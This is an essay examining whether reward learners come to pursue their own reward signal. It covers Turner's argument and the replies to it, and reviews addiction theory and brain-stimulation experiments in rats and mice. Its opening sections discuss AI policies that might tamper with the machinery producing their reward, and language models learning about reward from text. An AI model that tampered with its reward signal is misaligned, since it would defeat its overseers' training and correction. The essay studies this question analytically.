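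Gradual change is a more serious problem, because foresight protects a learner only from changes it notices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each weekend of drug use brings good company and weakens the pull of everything else by 3 percent. Hardly anyone would give up a good weekend to avoid so small a loss, but after twenty weekends the pull of everything else is down to 54 percent of what it was. Someone who might well refuse the first weekend if they considered all twenty together may never reach one that seems worth refusing if they take them one at a time, judging each by the values the last one left them with.

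Ordinary learning could drift in the same way without any drug. One critic of Turner's essay argued that the outcome and the reward nearly always differ slightly, so a learner that attends to the reward will keep earning slightly more than one that attends to the outcome. Byrnes replied that this advantage may not decide what is learned, since some learning methods favour one way of thinking even when another earns a little more.

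### What Turner has changed

In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, because this isn't true in general. He now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction weakens his argument a little, because if reward can also create new ways of thinking, a learner that has never thought about reward might start to.

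A September 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without using a model of the world to plan. REINFORCE, the rule in Branwen's example, is one of them. People do plan, so we have to rely mainly on Byrnes's version to explain human refusals, though Turner expects similar conclusions to hold for many planners.

Turner made the largest concession in 2025. He had argued that thoughts about reward arrive too late in training to become a learner's main motive. He no longer thinks this holds for language models, which learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. He still thinks it is roughly true of people, who care about their friends and interests long before they hear that the brain has a reward system.

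Olli Järviniemi ranked *Reward is not the optimization target* among the best essays of its year on the forum where it appeared. He later withdrew his review, then restored it with a clarification. He thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in AI systems, but he takes from the essay that this doesn't follow from the definition of reward learning, and that anyone who expects reward-seeking has to argue for it.

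## The case that contact with the signal changes what the learner wants

A learner could end up working for its reward signal without ever having aimed at it. One reply to Turner's essay accepts his claim that reward training does not by default produce a learner whose objective is reward, but argues that wireheading can still be likely. It distinguishes the policy, the part of a learner that turns situations into actions, from the algorithm that adjusts the policy as rewards arrive. Even if the policy's objectives concern only things in the world, the algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, and the policies that would earn the most include some that tamper with the machinery producing it.

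According to the reply, a policy inside a physical machine couldn't aim at "reward" as such, because the word doesn't refer to any single thing. The machine has a program that scores events, a register that stores the score, and a processor made of transistors. A policy might want the register to hold a large number, but that is a preference about an object in the world, much like a preference about diamonds. So a learner can wirehead because it cares about a particular register or lever, without having reward as its objective.

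The reply extends this to people. The planning parts of a brain can predict that an electrode would produce a great deal of reward, but they have other goals, and people identify with those parts. The reward circuitry can't plan, so the electrode doesn't affect it until the current arrives. The circuitry then begins to change the rest of the brain so that the person wants to keep the electrode in. On this account, addiction begins when the planning parts fail to foresee what a drug will do.

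Learners won't necessarily discover tampering just because it would earn the most reward. In Turner's example, the learning algorithm would addict the learner as soon as it tried the drug, but the learner never tries it. Something besides the size of the reward has to bring about the first contact, such as curiosity, a prescription or an experimenter's switch. The argument also needs an account of what contact does to a learner, and addiction research supplies two. In one, cues for the drug trigger stronger wanting with each use. In the other, the drug causes a prediction error in the brain that no amount of learning can cancel.

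### A pull that grows without the pleasure

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that people start taking drugs for pleasure and carry on to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, list facts that don't fit this view: nicotine gives little pleasure, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. They proposed their alternative, incentive-sensitization theory, in 1993.

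This case depends on a special sense of "wanting". Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses quotation marks to distinguish this "wanting" from considered desires, such as the desire to finish a degree. "Wanting" is the pull of rewards and their cues, and it can move people who don't notice it. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward, which can also show in behaviour without a reported feeling.

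The theory combines three findings. Repeated drug use with gaps in between makes the dopamine system react more strongly in susceptible animals and people. This change, called sensitization, lasts for months or years after the drug stops. The third finding is that dopamine drives "wanting" but not "liking". If all three findings are right, drug cues will trigger stronger wanting as use continues, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. The wanting comes in bursts, when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and it depends on the setting. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

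Robinson and Berridge at first believed that dopamine produced pleasure, but rats' facial reactions to taste changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the licking, but the drugs had no effect on it. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the rats' striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, yet they showed normal "liking" when a sweet solution ran into their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike it. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system in healthy rats, the rats pursued and ate more food without showing any more "liking" for it.

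Studies of people also find that wanting a reward can differ from liking it. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. In an experiment by Fischman, cocaine users chose between a button that gave saline and one that gave a very low dose of cocaine. They said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Writers often cite patient B-19, who stimulated his own brain through implanted electrodes, as another person who wanted the reward more than he enjoyed it.

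The treatment of Parkinson's disease is close to an unplanned experiment on contact with the reward signal. The disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 percent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Unmedicated Parkinson's patients are less likely than other people to have such problems. Some patients also take far more of another Parkinson's drug, L-dopa, than their doctors prescribed, and visit several neurologists to get it, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

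These patients took the drugs to be able to move, so a hidden desire for the signal can't explain how they began. But many of their urges are for casinos and shops rather than the pills, so the drugs seem to have strengthened the desire for ordinary rewards as well as creating a new desire. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports something similar in rats. The rats first learned that a cue predicted a reward, and only then received cocaine. After repeated cocaine and a period without it, the cue made them press a lever more. The cue had no clear effect on rats that had received no cocaine, though the experimenters had chosen conditions in which normal rats would respond little.

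Rats that meet a metal rod that gives a mildly painful shock normally touch it once or twice and then keep away. But when experimenters used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, each time a rat met the rod, the rat kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The same stimulation made rats pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, or the reverse, depending on which the experimenters paired it with. The shocks seem to have stayed unpleasant, so these rats "wanted" something they didn't "like". This suggests that direct stimulation of the amygdala can put a brain in such a state, but drug use may seldom have so extreme an effect.

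The evidence is weakest for drugs. A rat's face shows whether it enjoys a taste, but not whether it enjoys an injection into a vein. For drug "liking", the theory relies mostly on what people say, and Berridge argues elsewhere that people report their own reactions poorly.

### Withdrawal, habit and choice

Supporters of the older view still hold that distress drives addiction. They say the brain counters each dose with an opposing reaction, which grows with use until the person takes the drug mainly for relief. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people use drugs this way, but they point out that if distress drove addiction, relieving it should cure addiction, and it doesn't. In one study, people who stopped heavy cocaine use had fairly mild and brief symptoms, and no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Withdrawal may also drive drug use partly by making cues for the drug more attractive,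 which would increase "wanting".

A more serious criticism was that rats allowed to take cocaine for six hours or more a day, which behaved most like addicts, showed no sensitization. Researchers later found sensitization when they tested such rats thirty days after the cocaine stopped. Heavy use seems to produce a temporary tolerance that hides sensitization for days or weeks. This reply is convincing because researchers tested it by waiting, but since the theory can explain both a strong and a weak response to a drug, its proponents need to say in advance how long the weak response will last.

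Some researchers think addicts have too little dopamine activity, and cite scans showing fewer of one type of dopamine receptor. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use could cause the loss, that some studies don't find it, and that the same people often show exaggerated brain responses to drug cues. They also suggest that scans miss these exaggerated responses because users never get drugs in a hospital laboratory. Dopamine responses to cocaine were stronger when users could prepare the drug with their own equipment.

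The theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to "liking", so addicts can enjoy their drugs as much as ever without contradicting it. Other critics pointed out that addicts often do, and mistakenly took this to refute the theory. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, since a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline.

Robinson and Berridge think habit alone can't explain addiction, because the flexible effort people put into getting drugs requires a strong motive. A habit in the psychologist's sense is automatic, like lighting a cigarette at the end of a meal. But someone who needs money for heroin by tonight, and whose usual dealer has disappeared, has to solve a new problem. This matters for the wireheading debate because, if Robinson and Berridge are right, contact with the reward signal can give a learner a goal it will plan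 for, as well as a reflex.

Whether anyone is compelled to take drugs depends partly on what "compelled" means. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* objects that models based on prediction errors portray addiction as a pathological compulsion, and suggests that they may misdescribe addicts' experience. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts choose, respond to incentives and often resist. They compare the urge to take drugs to a starving person's desire for food, which someone can resist several times but seldom every time. As an invented example, if a person had a 99 percent chance of resisting each urge, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

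### An error that learning cannot cancel

According to incentive sensitization, the brain's reaction to the drug changes. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, showed that a learner could become addicted even if its reaction to each dose stayed the same. Redish applied to drugs much the same idea that Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had proposed for the electrode, a prediction error δ that expectation can't cancel. Cocaine could produce such an error because it raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the learner expected a reward.

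He wrote the error as

δ = max{γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

where D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes by chemistry alone. (In his version the discount also depends on how long the learner waits.) When D is zero, what remains is the ordinary rule, except that δ can't go below zero. When D is positive, δ can never fall below D, however high the value of taking the drug has already climbed.

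With a learning rate α of 0.1, no discounting, and nothing of value after the reward, a meal with r = 1 gives smaller and smaller errors until its value settles at 1. A drug with the same reward and a surge of D = 0.2 gives δ = 1.2 on the first dose, which raises the drug's value to 0.12. Once that value has passed 1, every further dose still gives δ = 0.2 and adds 0.02.

| Times taken | Value of the meal | Value of the drug |
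|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 4.66 |

A hundred doses add at least 2 to the drug's value, which keeps rising with each further dose. This happens only because the formula sets a floor on the error. If the drug added 0.2 to the error and expectation could cancel it, the value would settle at 1.2, as it would for a slightly better meal.

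At the start, this learner would choose an evening with friends worth 2 over the drug. The drug's value overtakes the evening's at the 68th dose. Redish's learner can reach that dose because it picks each option with a probability that depends on its value, so it still takes the drug occasionally. A learner that always took the better option would never take enough doses. In his simulations, which used a much smaller surge of 0.025, the learner became more likely to choose the drug as it gained experience, and less likely if the alternative was large. It also became less sensitive to cost. When he raised the cost, the number of natural rewards it took fell about twice as steeply as the number of doses.

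The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had argued that an addict might be choosing the best available option, weighing present enjoyment against later harm. The learner in Redish's model instead ends up turning down larger rewards for a smaller one because it overestimates the smaller one. For this to happen, the learner need not have cared about dopamine, or about reward, before it first took the drug.

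Redish thought it highly unlikely that the values grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he reduced the effect of all rewards and surges by 1 percent with each dose, he got similar behaviour with finite values. In the example above, the surges could then add at most about 2 in total. After a hundred doses, a meal would deliver only 37 percent of its original reward, so the drug would gain on other rewards partly because they had shrunk.

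The model also handles abstinence badly. In models of this kind, the learner unlearns the value of a reward that stops coming, but animals that have stopped responding for a missing reward quickly start again in the right circumstances. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) describes a revised model meant to explain this. An account of addiction needs a revision like this, because otherwise it predicts that enough failed attempts to get a drug will erase the effects of earlier contact with it.

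### The test with two cues

The boldest prediction of the 2004 model was that drugs should not show an effect called blocking. In blocking, an animal first learns that a light predicts food. If a tone then sounds together with the light and the same food follows, the animal learns little about the tone, because the light has already reduced the error, δ, to zero. With a drug in place of the food, Redish's formula keeps δ at D or more, so the animal should learn about the tone too.

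Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007, and their rats showed blocking. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reports this failed prediction and another. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. A learner that compares what it gets with what it expected should value the remaining lever less. The model implies that the lever should gain value, since even a small dose adds some, but the results contradicted this.

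Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine is a poor test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine that neurons have already released and inhibits their firing, while nicotine increases the bursts of firing that signal errors. The researchers trained 134 rats, some with food as the reward and some with nicotine. After training, a rat could press one lever that switched on the second cue and another that did nothing. If the first lever's share of presses is 0.5, the cue had no appeal.

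| Reward | Share of presses when an earlier cue already predicted the reward | Share when no earlier cue did |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The food rats showed blocking and the nicotine rats did not. But neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more than chance, so there may have been no learning about that cue for an earlier one to block. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant.

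The researchers then looked at the seven nicotine rats that had worked hardest for the first cue. Their share of presses dropped from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second. Among the eight food rats that had worked hardest, it dropped from 0.92 to 0.66. Only the drop in the food rats was significant, and Jaffe and colleagues concluded that blocking does not occur with nicotine in high responders. But with seven rats, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance. And because the experimenters picked these rats for their extreme scores on the first cue, their scores were likely to fall somewhat on the second anyway.

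In the 2021 chapter, Redish calls the result "exactly as predicted" and describes high responders that showed blocking for food but not for nicotine, but no rat in the experiment received both rewards. His stronger point is that most animals that take drugs don't lose control, so a model of addiction might apply only to a minority. To test that, researchers would have to identify the vulnerable animals by some other measure first and then run the blocking experiment on enough of them.

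Another of the model's predictions did better. The model implies that an experienced animal has two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug itself, whereas with food the surge moves from the reward to the cue. Researchers have seen both surges with cocaine. But Aragona and colleagues found in 2009 that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region at the base of the striatum, so a model with a single error signal is too simple.

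Other models keep the general idea but drop the disputed prediction. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a threshold for reward that rises after long exposure to the drug, and cocaine then does show blocking. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), the pull of a cue depends on the brain's present state as well as on past learning. Stress or a sensitized dopamine system could therefore strengthen the pull at once, without another dose, whereas in Redish's model the value can rise only when the learner takes the drug again. The model of Zhang and colleagues more naturally fits someone who relapses after a year without the drug.

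### Goal or teaching signal

A rat might press a lever to get stimulation, as a hungry rat might press one to get food. Or the stimulation might strengthen the pressing without becoming a goal for the rat. Either could produce fast pressing. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice quickly learned to press for pulses of light that excited their dopamine neurons, and three mice changed levers when the experimenters swapped which one delivered the light. A simple learner that strengthens whichever action is rewarded would do the same, given time.

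Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, tested whether rats connect a sound with the particular reward it predicts or give it only a general value. They taught eleven rats that one sound led to sugar pellets and another to one second of light that made their dopamine neurons fire. Separately, the rats learned to press one lever for pellets and another for the light. In the final test, the sounds played but neither lever delivered anything. If the rats had connected each sound with its particular reward, they should press the lever for that reward. If the sounds had only a general value, they should press both levers more.

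For six of the rats, the light pulsed 20 times a second, close to the rate at which these neurons fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward. They pressed for the light when every press delivered it, but largely gave up when it took five or ten presses, even though they kept working for pellets. The sound paired with the light had no reliable effect on how much they pressed either lever. For the other five rats, the light pulsed 50 times a second, a typical rate in self-stimulation experiments. These rats worked about as hard for the light as for food, and the sound paired with it led them to press the lever that delivered it. They had apparently come to treat the stimulation as a specific reward.

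The slower pulses could still produce learning. Nine other rats went through a blocking procedure with food, and when the experimenters added a 20-pulse burst as the food arrived, the rats learned about the redundant sound. The experimenters then made that food unpleasant by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and the rats responded less to the sound, which showed that they had learned to associate it with that particular food.

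Extra dopamine on top of a fully predicted reward therefore kept learning going, much as Redish's formula implies. But Redish supposed that the surge would inflate the value of whatever led to it, whereas these rats learned something about food. Accounts in which a burst of dopamine simply adds value have difficulty explaining this result.

The two rates produced about the same number of nerve impulses, but the faster pulses produced more of them at the start of the second and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Millard and colleagues conclude that self-stimulation at high rates is weak evidence about ordinary learning, because ordinary learning doesn't involve dopamine as an experience in its own right. They suggest that high-rate self-stimulation may be more like drug use, and that people with addictions seek drugs for a specific experience. However, the groups were small.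 Rats will also poke their noses into a hole thousands of times for the slower pulses if every poke triggers them, so those pulses have some value to the rats.

If the result holds, strong stimulation can make a learner pursue the signal as a goal when it had no interest in it before. The reply to Turner allows for wireheading without that goal, and weak or brief contact might produce wireheading of that kind. The five rats with the faster light had gone further than that. But even a rat that has the goal may be pursuing more than the dopamine. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, some rats received a cue with the stimulation and others received the stimulation alone. The rats with the cue made many more extra nose pokes while the laser was already on, when poking earned them nothing.

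### What the view predicts

If contact changes what learners want, those with no experience of direct access should rarely pursue it, even if they know about it. Those who make contact should mostly do so for other reasons, such as company, curiosity or medical treatment. The view that earlier values hold predicts much the same, so these patterns can't separate the two views. But under that view, a learner with foresight should also refuse direct access on principle, whereas if contact causes the change, a learner might be indifferent beforehand and could accept an offer that seemed harmless.

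After contact, people should be strongly drawn back to the drug, and the pull should depend more on what the drug did to the brain than on how much they enjoyed it. Knowledge of the drug should give little protection, so a pharmacologist who became a regular user should be about as likely to get hooked as anyone else with the same exposure. Some people should be much more vulnerable than others. PsyPost's *Study with 'never-smokers' sheds light on the earliest stages of nicotine dependence* (2015) describes a Johns Hopkins experiment that found such differences among 18 adults who had never smoked, and in which nicotine became reinforcing.

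Larger doses, faster delivery and more repetition should all increase the pull. In Redish's formula, doubling D doubles what each later dose adds. There is good evidence for the effect of repetition. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* (Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar, 2011), rats earned cocaine together with a visual cue and later got a lever that produced only the cue. They pressed this lever after 24 sessions with cocaine but not after three.

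Drugs that reach the brain faster tend to be more addictive, but in the same experiment the cue became equally attractive to the rats whether each injection took 5 seconds or 90. If speed does affect addiction in rats, it must do so in some way other than by making the cue more attractive.

The pattern of use may matter as much as the amount. Robinson and Berridge report that rats taking cocaine in short binges separated by pauses become more sensitized, and behave more like addicts, than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day. A theory in which each dose adds a fixed amount to the drug's value doesn't explain why the pauses matter, but sensitization does, because it develops best when exposure is intermittent.

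## What animals give up for brain stimulation

Hours of lever pressing show that an animal keeps returning to its reward signal, but not what it would give up for that signal. The claim that rats will starve for brain stimulation depends mostly on later experiments in which hungry rats had to choose between food and stimulation.

### Rats that starved and rats that ate

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let hungry rats press for food while stimulation of the hypothalamus or the septal area was also available. Some starved themselves. Rossi and Stutz (1978) report in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* that, in that experiment and others, starvation occurred mainly in rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle.

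Spies published a similar experiment in the same year. The rats made a series of separate choices between food and stimulation. Those with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation even when they had gone without food for a long time, but rats with electrodes elsewhere did not.

Some rats will therefore starve for the current, depending largely on where the electrode is. The starving rats may also have lost their appetite rather than given up food they wanted. The lateral hypothalamus contains what researchers then called a feeding centre, where current can make a rat eat. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every animal that ate in response to the current also pressed for it at a high rate. Spies suggested that the current imitated the brain's own signal that food had arrived and so switched off the rat's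 hunger. Routtenberg and Lindy suggested that it changed the rats' temperature and blood sugar and made them more active, all of which can reduce eating.

### Lost appetite or preference

Rossi and Stutz tested whether loss of appetite could explain why the rats starved. If so, the current should reduce eating even when the rat did nothing to receive it. And if the current imitated food in particular, it should not make a thirsty rat neglect water.

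The experimenters used 16 rats that had pressed for stimulation at least 50 times in ten minutes, and set each rat's current to the level that produced the fastest pressing. The test box had a stimulation lever on one wall and a water lever on the opposite wall. The rats got all their water in one 30-minute session a day. Once the rats were pressing steadily for water, the experimenters also switched on the stimulation lever for four days and recorded exactly when each rat stimulated itself.

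The experimenters then switched off the stimulation lever again, and the rats went back to pressing for water. For the next four days, the experimenters played the tapes back, so that each rat received its own earlier pattern of stimulation without pressing for it. After a two-week break, they repeated the procedure with food instead of water.

Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for food or water at less than half its earlier rate on all four days and its rate did not increase over that time. Eight of the 16 rats deprived themselves of water, and the same eight deprived themselves of food. If the two tests had been unrelated, the chance of an exact match would have been 1 in 12,870.

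The rats did not eat or drink significantly less when the stimulation came from the tape. The only significant change was that the self-depriving rats ate more than before, perhaps because they were still regaining weight. The experimenters also gave each rat ten 30-second periods of stimulation near food, water and wooden blocks, and no rat ate, drank or gnawed in response.

These results suggest that the rats still wanted food but wanted the stimulation more. During the playback, when a rat could have both together, it ate. When the two levers competed, time at the food lever meant less stimulation, and half the rats stopped eating. Rats in other laboratories gave up other things they needed. In 1967 Eckert and Lewis removed rats' adrenal glands, which leaves a rat in need of extra salt, and found that the rats sometimes chose stimulation over salt.

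However, the playback test can't show whether the rats weighed food against current and chose the current, or were caught in a loop in which each pulse prompted the next press. If each pulse left an urge for the next, as some of Olds's critics had proposed, the rats may have felt that urge during the playback too, but eaten because the stimulation lever was switched off and they couldn't act on it. Spies's separate trials make the loop less likely, because the rat had to choose again on each trial.

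Unrequested stimulation can also affect how much an animal eats. In *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption*, experimenters used light to excite the dopamine neurons of mice that had gone without food overnight, then offered them jellies containing 10, 20 or 30 percent sugar. The stimulated mice ate less of the sweetest jelly than control mice did. So a mouse that chooses this kind of stimulation over sugar may do so partly because the stimulation makes it want sugar less.

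Electrode position almost perfectly predicted which of Rossi and Stutz's rats would neglect food and water. Seven of the eight self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. None of the other eight had an electrode in the bundle, although three had one close by. The self-depriving rats had also pressed faster for stimulation than the others before they had to choose between it and food or water.

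Rossi and Stutz believed that the bundle matters because current there is more rewarding, since its fibres run close together and one electrode can excite many of them. They acknowledged that their experiment couldn't separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of its location. Doing so would require finding a site elsewhere in the brain that supports equally fast pressing, and they knew of no successful attempt.

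### Half an hour a day or all day

In a closed economy, an animal gets a good such as food only during the test session, while in an open economy it also gets that good outside the session. Rossi and Stutz used a closed economy, which makes the starvation more striking, because nobody fed the rats afterwards to make up for missed food. By the fourth day, a self-depriving rat had felt the effects of three days with very little food, yet it still neglected the food lever.

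But the sessions were also very short, which made starvation more likely. A rat that spends 80 percent of its time on stimulation and the rest on food has 6 minutes to eat in a 30-minute session, which may well be too little. If both levers work all day, it has nearly five hours. The same preference might therefore lead a rat to starve in short sessions but not with all-day access.

Valenstein and Beer reported in 1964 on a rat that had continuous access to stimulation. It pressed the lever an average of 29.2 times a minute for 20 days, or about 840,000 times in total. A rat can't live that long without water, so it must have left the lever regularly to drink, and almost certainly to eat as well. The pressing rate doesn't show whether it ate enough to keep its weight. Still, the rat survived the 20 days, so a strong attraction to the current and unlimited access to it are not enough to kill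 a rat.

Valenstein and Beer's rat may have had a less rewarding electrode than the rats that starved, which weakens this comparison. A better experiment would test the same rats on both schedules, with the same electrodes and current. If the rats that starved in short sessions ate normally when sessions lasted all day, the schedule would be the main cause of the starvation. Species may matter too, since some early experiments found that monkeys preferred food to stimulation.

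### How much stimulation an animal takes

In *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two rats that could control the current of their own brain stimulation kept it within fairly narrow bounds instead of turning it up whenever they could. Pressing one lever delivered a brief burst of stimulation and raised the current slightly for the next one. Pressing the other delivered the same burst and lowered the current. Both rats kept the current within bounds by switching between the levers. The levers worked for five minutes and then stopped working for five, over a total of 360 minutes for one rat and 240 for the other.

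The two rats may have been keeping the current at its most rewarding level, since a stronger current can spread to cells whose stimulation rats dislike. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that they had had enough reward. It does show that the amount of current is not the same as the amount of reward, and that a rat can adjust the current to its liking.

Light that excites only dopamine neurons avoids most of this spread. The mice in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* pressed as much in a second hour of stimulation as in the first, so they did not become sated as they would with food. When the number of presses required for each stimulation rose from one to three and then five, they pressed more and got about the same number of stimulations. But when the requirement rose by five presses after every stimulation, they soon slowed down. They also quit almost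 immediately when the light stopped coming, whereas animals working for food usually give up more gradually.

In another test, the light pulsed for as long as the mouse held the lever down. The four mice made shorter presses as they trained, although they should have learned to hold on if the light felt good while it lasted. The experimenters concluded that the stimulation wasn't an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong, though it might have produced a delayed one. The onset of the stimulation may instead matter most. This would make sense if the light acts like a prediction error, which marks a change for the better, but the experiment didn't test this idea.

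Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, measured how much of its time a rat will give up for an electrical reward. Their six rats had to hold down a lever for a set total time to earn each burst of current, and this time was the price. A rat that wasn't holding the lever could groom, rest or explore. If we leave out some corrections, and assume that the rat's share of time at the lever can range from none to all, their model is

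share of time = Rᵃ / (Rᵃ + (P/Pₑ)ᵃ)

Here R is the strength of the reward, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that the electrode can produce. P is the price, Pₑ is the price at which the rat gives half its time to the strongest reward, and a sets how sharply it responds to changes in the offer. With invented values of a = 2 and Pₑ = 20 seconds, the model gives these results:

| Price of one stimulation | Time spent on the strongest reward | Time spent on a reward half as strong |
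|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 94% | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 50% | 20% |
| 40 seconds | 20% | 6% |
| 80 seconds | 6% | 2% |

If each reward required 5 seconds of work, this rat would seem unable to leave the lever. If it required 40 seconds, the same rat with the same electrode would spend four-fifths of its time doing other things. Breton and colleagues note that rats don't get their fill of the current and work tirelessly for it when it is strong. But even a rat that never gets its fill can stop working for the current when each reward requires too much work. Most of the famous cases of non-stop pressing come from tests in which each press required very little of the animal.

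### Light against sugar and fat

In recent experiments, mice could choose between stimulating their dopamine neurons and eating or drinking something they like. These experiments are open economies, meaning the mice can eat freely at other times. They therefore measure what a well-fed animal prefers, and a mouse that gives up a sweet drink isn't risking its life.

In *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, eight mice could drink from two bottles. One contained sugar water, and the other either plain water or water with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. On some days, every third lick at the second bottle triggered a one-second pulse of light.

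| Second bottle | Preference for sugar, light off | Preference for sugar, light on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain water | 84.6% | 53.3% |
| Sucralose | 81.7% | 19.9% |

Adding the light to plain water made it about as attractive as sugar, and the mice clearly preferred the second bottle only when it offered both light and a sweet taste. The light therefore seems to have added to the value of an ordinary reward, much as the electrical current adds to the value of sweet solutions in rats. Stimulation doesn't reproduce every effect of a reward, though. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, mice would poke their noses into a hole to get stimulation, but it did not influence their decisions in another task the way natural rewards did.

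The largest test of this kind is in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026). Mice learned that one cue and lever led to a drop of fat solution, and that another cue and lever led to light on their dopamine neurons. They could then choose between the two. When the light came in only two short bursts, 27 of 68 mice preferred the fat, 13 preferred the light, and 28 had no clear preference.

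The researchers then offered 27 of the mice a much stronger stimulation of thirty bursts. Six still preferred the fat, 14 shifted towards the light, and seven preferred the light at either strength. Another 27 mice had learned with thirty bursts from the start, and all of them preferred the light to the fat. If earlier values hold, some mice that learned to like the fat when the stimulation was weak should still prefer it when the stimulation gets stronger. The results fit that prediction, but the researchers didn't design this comparison, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

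Convenience may also explain part of the light's advantage. A mouse had to walk to a spout to lick up the fat, but the light reached its brain wherever the mouse was.

More practice with the weak light did not make it more attractive. Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 mice at least 500 further trials over about a month. The mice that had preferred fat still did, and those with no preference moved slightly towards the fat. Redish's model of addiction implies that the value of the light should have kept rising, along with the dopamine response to the cue that predicted it. The light still produced a burst of dopamine in experienced mice, whereas the delivery of fat no longer did. But the response to the cue stayed the same.

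This is evidence against the idea that contact with the reward signal makes any learner want it more and more. It is consistent with the milder claim that stimulation gains value through contact and that this value then levels off. It also doesn't show what a month of the strong stimulation would have done.

The mice varied widely in how much they preferred the light, although they were almost genetically identical. The light released about as much dopamine in the mice that preferred it as in those that didn't. The best predictor of a mouse's choice was how much more dopamine it released at one cue than at the other (a correlation of 0.55 in the first experiment). A mouse's preference therefore depended on the value it had learned to attach to the light as well as on how much dopamine the light released.

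People who think that learners will pursue their reward signal can reply that, for some mice, two bursts of light were less rewarding than a drop of fat. The shift towards the light at thirty bursts supports this reply. But on this account, an animal treats direct access to its reward signal like any other reward, and chooses it when it is strong enough and easy enough to get compared with the alternatives.

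### Stimulation that comes with a shock

A well-fed mouse loses little by giving up fat, so experimenters have also tested whether mice will accept pain for stimulation. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) let mice press a lever to receive thirty bursts of light. Over 12 days of this, the mice came to earn the daily maximum of 80 stimulations in less than an hour. After three days of shorter sessions, every third stimulation came with a half-second electric shock to the feet, which followed a warning cue. Other mice went through a similar procedure with cocaine or sugar water. The researchers classed a mouse as persisting if its intake fell by less than 20 percent and as stopping if it fell by more than 80 percent.

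| Reward | Mice | Persisted | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The result for cocaine seems fairly stable, since 8 of 35 mice persisted in a later experiment, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*. The result for sugar is less informative, because the researchers had adjusted the shock until it stopped mice pressing for sugar, and these mice had as much ordinary food as they wanted. The table therefore shows that many mice will put up with more pain for the light than for a treat, but not whether they would put up with more for the light than for food when starving.

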